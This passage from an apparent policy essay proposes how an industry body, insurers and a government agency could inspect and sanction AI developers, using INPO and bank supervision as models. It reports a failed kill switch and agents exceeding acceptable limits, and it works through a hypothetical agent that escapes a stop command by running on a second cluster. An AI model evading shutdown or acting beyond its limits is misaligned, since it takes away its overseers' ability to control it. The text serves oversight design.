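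INPO's two-year inspection cycle would be far too slow for AI developers. If a developer's shutdown system broke and nobody repaired it for 30 days, a one-day visit on a random date every two years would have about a 4 percent chance of falling within that period. Quarterly visits would raise the chance to about 33 percent. They would still miss most faults of this length, so the body would also need information between visits.

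Bank supervision offers a better model. The largest American banks send their supervisors some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and examiners investigate particular subjects in more depth. An AI developer could report each week how many agent actions its monitors blocked, how quickly staff answered alerts, and how long its shutdown drills took. Developers would all have to measure these the same way. INPO's stations, including those abroad, began reporting the same data only about three years ago, and Place said the resulting comparison had been "incredibly important".

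Companies may learn to produce good numbers, so inspectors should add surprise drills and choose which records to read. They should also visit when the risk changes, such as when a developer starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Amodei would require risk assessments at those moments. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would give inspectors time to examine a new model and which the responsible agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

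Anthropic's own 14-day trial leaves less time, and during the wait the company may use a model for security and safety research if it has found the model safe to use internally. The exception is sensible, but an inspector would have to check what the company counted as safety research, since a better way to monitor a model could also help to train the next one.

Developers could fairly object if the industry body, their insurer and several governments all asked for the same tests. Sharing the evidence would reduce the burden, but one inspector's mistakes would then affect everyone who relied on it.

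### Bad grades and near misses

INPO keeps its grades confidential so that plant staff will speak freely. AI developers have another reason for secrecy, because publishing a weakness could help attackers exploit it. As a compromise, an AI industry body could give the full report to the government and the insurer immediately, and publish the grade with a short explanation once the developer has fixed the fault or missed its deadline.

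Other members' chief executives should learn about serious faults, but perhaps not every grade. Google's parent company, Meta and now Anthropic are publicly traded, so a rival's executive who heard about a bad grade early would have information that could move the graded company's share price. The body would have to forbid its members' staff from trading on such information.

The same conflict between frankness and openness affects incident reports, and the number of incidents makes it worse. Fladgate cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Ten analysts who each read ten records a day would need 200 working days to read 20,000 records.

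The body would therefore need different rules for different events. A developer might have 72 hours, the deadline New York's law sets for safety incidents, to report an escape, a failed shutdown or harm to an outsider. It could send near misses in monthly batches, and the body would investigate a random sample. Software can help find patterns in the rest. INPO already uses AI to tag events by keyword and follow trends, Place told Gallier.

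Developers would want a promise that nobody could use a near-miss report against them in court. The case for that promise is good if the developer reported promptly and nobody was hurt. It is much weaker if an outsider was harmed, because the victim may have no other way to learn what happened. A developer that hid an incident should face a heavier penalty than one that reported it. Otherwise, developers would be better off saying nothing.

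### Penalties and the public backstop

If the body fixed most enforcement steps in advance, developers would find it harder to protect one another or to punish a rival for profit. When a missed deadline automatically lowers a developer's grade and a second brings a fine, no competitor has to start a case or gets to decide one. The fines should go to safety research or to victims, since using them to cut the other members' dues would reward those members for finding fault.

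The penalties should start with a private warning and rise through a lower grade, a fine, publication and suspension. If insurance were compulsory, a suspended developer would also lose its cover. Only a government could take the final step of halting a model's release, training or internal use.

A government agency should serve as the public backstop, with the power to act without waiting for the industry body to refer a case, because a body that controlled referrals could protect its members by never making one. The agency should also approve the body's rules, which would give members a stronger defense under competition law. An antitrust exemption could cover only the inspections, warnings and penalties that the agency had approved, and exclude prices, launch dates and any slowdown the agency had not authorized.

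Some developers would also like a good grade to protect them from lawsuits. Amodei's plan would not allow this, rightly, because inspectors will miss things that a developer's own staff know about.

### How four arrangements compare

The table sets these elements against INPO, FINRA, the planned Standards Authority and the White House accord.

| Element | INPO | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
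|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody by law, but plants need membership to get insurance | Most brokers that deal with the public, by law | Nobody; three companies are planning it and wider membership is undecided | Nobody; six companies signed |
| Who governs | Its own chief executive and those of its members | A board with more outsiders than industry members | Not stated | No joint board; a committee of each company's directors |
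| Funding and staff | Members' dues; about 300 staff and 60 on loan | Members' fees; its own examiners | Not stated | Not stated |
| What the standards cover | How companies run their plants, in 15 areas | Treatment of customers, supervision of staff and other conduct | Tests before release, incident reports, existing promises and auditors | Controls on cyber, biological and chemical dangers and on unintended hacking |
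| How often it inspects | About every two years, with data in between | At least every four years, and more often for riskier firms | Not stated | Outside audits, with no frequency stated |
| Who sees the results | The company and its insurer; other chief executives learn which plants are weak | The public sees disciplinary decisions | Not stated | The company's board committee; others not stated |
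| Incident reports | Within six business days for the most urgent events | Within 30 days for many specified events | Planned, with details not stated | Not stated |
| Heaviest penalty | Suspension, which threatens insurance | Expulsion from the business | Not stated | No formal penalty |
| Public backstop | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC can overrule it | None planned at launch | None |
| Protection under competition law | Not stated | A defense based on SEC supervision | Not stated | Not stated |

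The gaps in the Standards Authority's column may only mean that its founders are still deciding. In September, Stan found no description of its enforcement powers. The accord's gaps are more telling because it is finished and signed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use different tests, making their results impossible to compare.

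The accord and the authority could fill some of each other's gaps. Meta and xAI signed the accord but are not among the authority's founders. If all six companies let the authority assign their auditors and set a common method, the authority would cover more of the industry and the accord's audits would be easier to compare. Neither would gain a public backstop, but the signatories left room for one, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

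### A developer that cannot stop its agent

Suppose that Alder, an imaginary developer, belongs to an industry body with the powers described above. The law requires Alder to carry catastrophe insurance, which it buys from a mutual insurer that accepts only members of the body. A federal agency can halt Alder's models, and inspectors arrive without warning to test whether Alder can stop a running agent. In a real case reported by Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it manually.

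The inspectors run 20 drills on agents doing long, harmless tasks. Alder has five minutes to stop each agent and all its copies. It succeeds in 16 drills. In the other four, the agent has started work on a second computing cluster that the stop command does not reach, and one copy runs for another 50 minutes. Twenty drills are a small sample, so the true failure rate could plausibly be from 6 to 44 percent, but even 6 percent is too high.

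**On day 1,** the inspectors tell Alder's chief executive about the fault and record it and its causes, as INPO does when it writes up an "area for improvement". Alder must immediately take its agents off the live internet and keep an engineer on duty who can cut off both clusters. It may dispute the finding, but must take these precautions in the meantime.

On day 3, the body warns the other members. The notice describes how a stop command can miss a second cluster, but leaves out Alder's name and product plans. With so few members, the others may guess who it was, but they need the warning because their own systems could have the same fault. Each has two weeks to run the same drill and report the result.

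On day 7, a panel with no one from a rival developer downgrades Alder's containment from 2 to 4, on a scale where 5 is worst. It gives the company until day 30 to fix the fault. The insurer and the federal agency see the grade immediately, but the public does not.

On day 30, the inspectors return. Passing another 20 drills would prove little, because a system that fails 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The inspectors need about 300 successful drills in a row to be similarly confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Software can run most of them, so this need not take long. If Alder passes, its grade recovers, the body publishes a short account, and the case closes, which is how most cases should end.

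But suppose nine of the 300 drills fail. Alder says that a 3 percent failure rate is good enough and that it will release its new agent next week. The insurer raises Alder's $120 million annual premium by 30 percent, or $36 million, which is too little to justify missing the launch.

The insurer could also threaten not to pay claims if Alder breaks the policy's conditions, which is one of the tools Trout lists. In a catastrophe, though, refusing to pay might leave the victims without compensation. It would be better for the insurer to pay them and then recover the money from Alder.

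On day 32, the body fines Alder $200 million under its membership contract and says it will suspend the company in five days. Alder refuses to pay and resigns from the body.

**Suspension is the last penalty a purely voluntary body could impose.** Alder no longer wants to be a member, but the body could still sue for the fine, publish the finding and warn Alder's customers. Some banks and hospitals might then refuse to buy the agent. In principle, a contract could also let the body ask a court to block the release, but few developers would sign one that gave their competitors' organization so much control over their products.

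**Day 33.** Resigning does not free Alder, because its insurance will end after a short notice period and the law in this example bars it from selling frontier models without cover. The body also sends its evidence to the federal agency. Officials there repeat some of the drills, hear Alder's side, and order the company to delay the release and keep the agent isolated until the fault is fixed. Alder can appeal to a court, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

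Alder might have a reasonable defense, because the five-minute limit was somebody's choice and a copy that runs for six minutes without internet access may be harmless. Whoever hears the appeal should consider whether the rule makes sense as well as whether Alder broke it. No American agency can yet issue an order like this one. Federal testers could repeat the drills if Alder agreed, but if they found the same fault, they could only try to persuade Alder to act.

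### How to recognize a hollow body

People outside the industry would not see most of this process, but they could look for signs that a body existed mainly to reassure them:

- **It never gives a bad grade.** If it inspected four areas at each of five developers every quarter, it would issue 80 grades a year. If 5 percent of them deserved to be bad, and the faults were unrelated, the chance of a year without one would be less than 2 percent.
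- **It never sanctions a member.** This is a bad sign if members keep having serious incidents or missing deadlines. It is weaker evidence if they fix faults on time.
- **Its inspectors cannot examine unreleased models.** They would miss the escapes that happen during testing.
- **Developers choose what the inspectors see.** They may do this by selecting the records, arranging every visit in advance or sending a lawyer to each interview.
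- **The public learns of incidents from victims, journalists or lawsuits.** Either members are not telling the body, or it is not acting on what they tell it.
- **It relaxes a standard shortly before a member would have failed it.** An honest revision is possible, but the body should explain it publicly and say who asked for it.
- **It does not publish basic figures.** It could release the number of inspections, grades, missed deadlines and penalties without revealing any secrets.
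- **Nobody can explain what happens when a member refuses to comply.** If the only answer is that the members have all promised to cooperate, the body has no enforcement power.

A good inspection program might make bad grades rarer over time, so their absence would be more suspicious in the third year than in the twentieth. Even in the twentieth year, inspectors may be missing faults, as INPO's did at Davis-Besse. Outsiders should therefore compare the grades with later problems, and worry most when a company with a top grade has a serious accident.

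Outsiders will have to wait for the Standards Authority to build a record of grades and penalties, but its founders could publish the rules on access, resignation and refusal before it opens.
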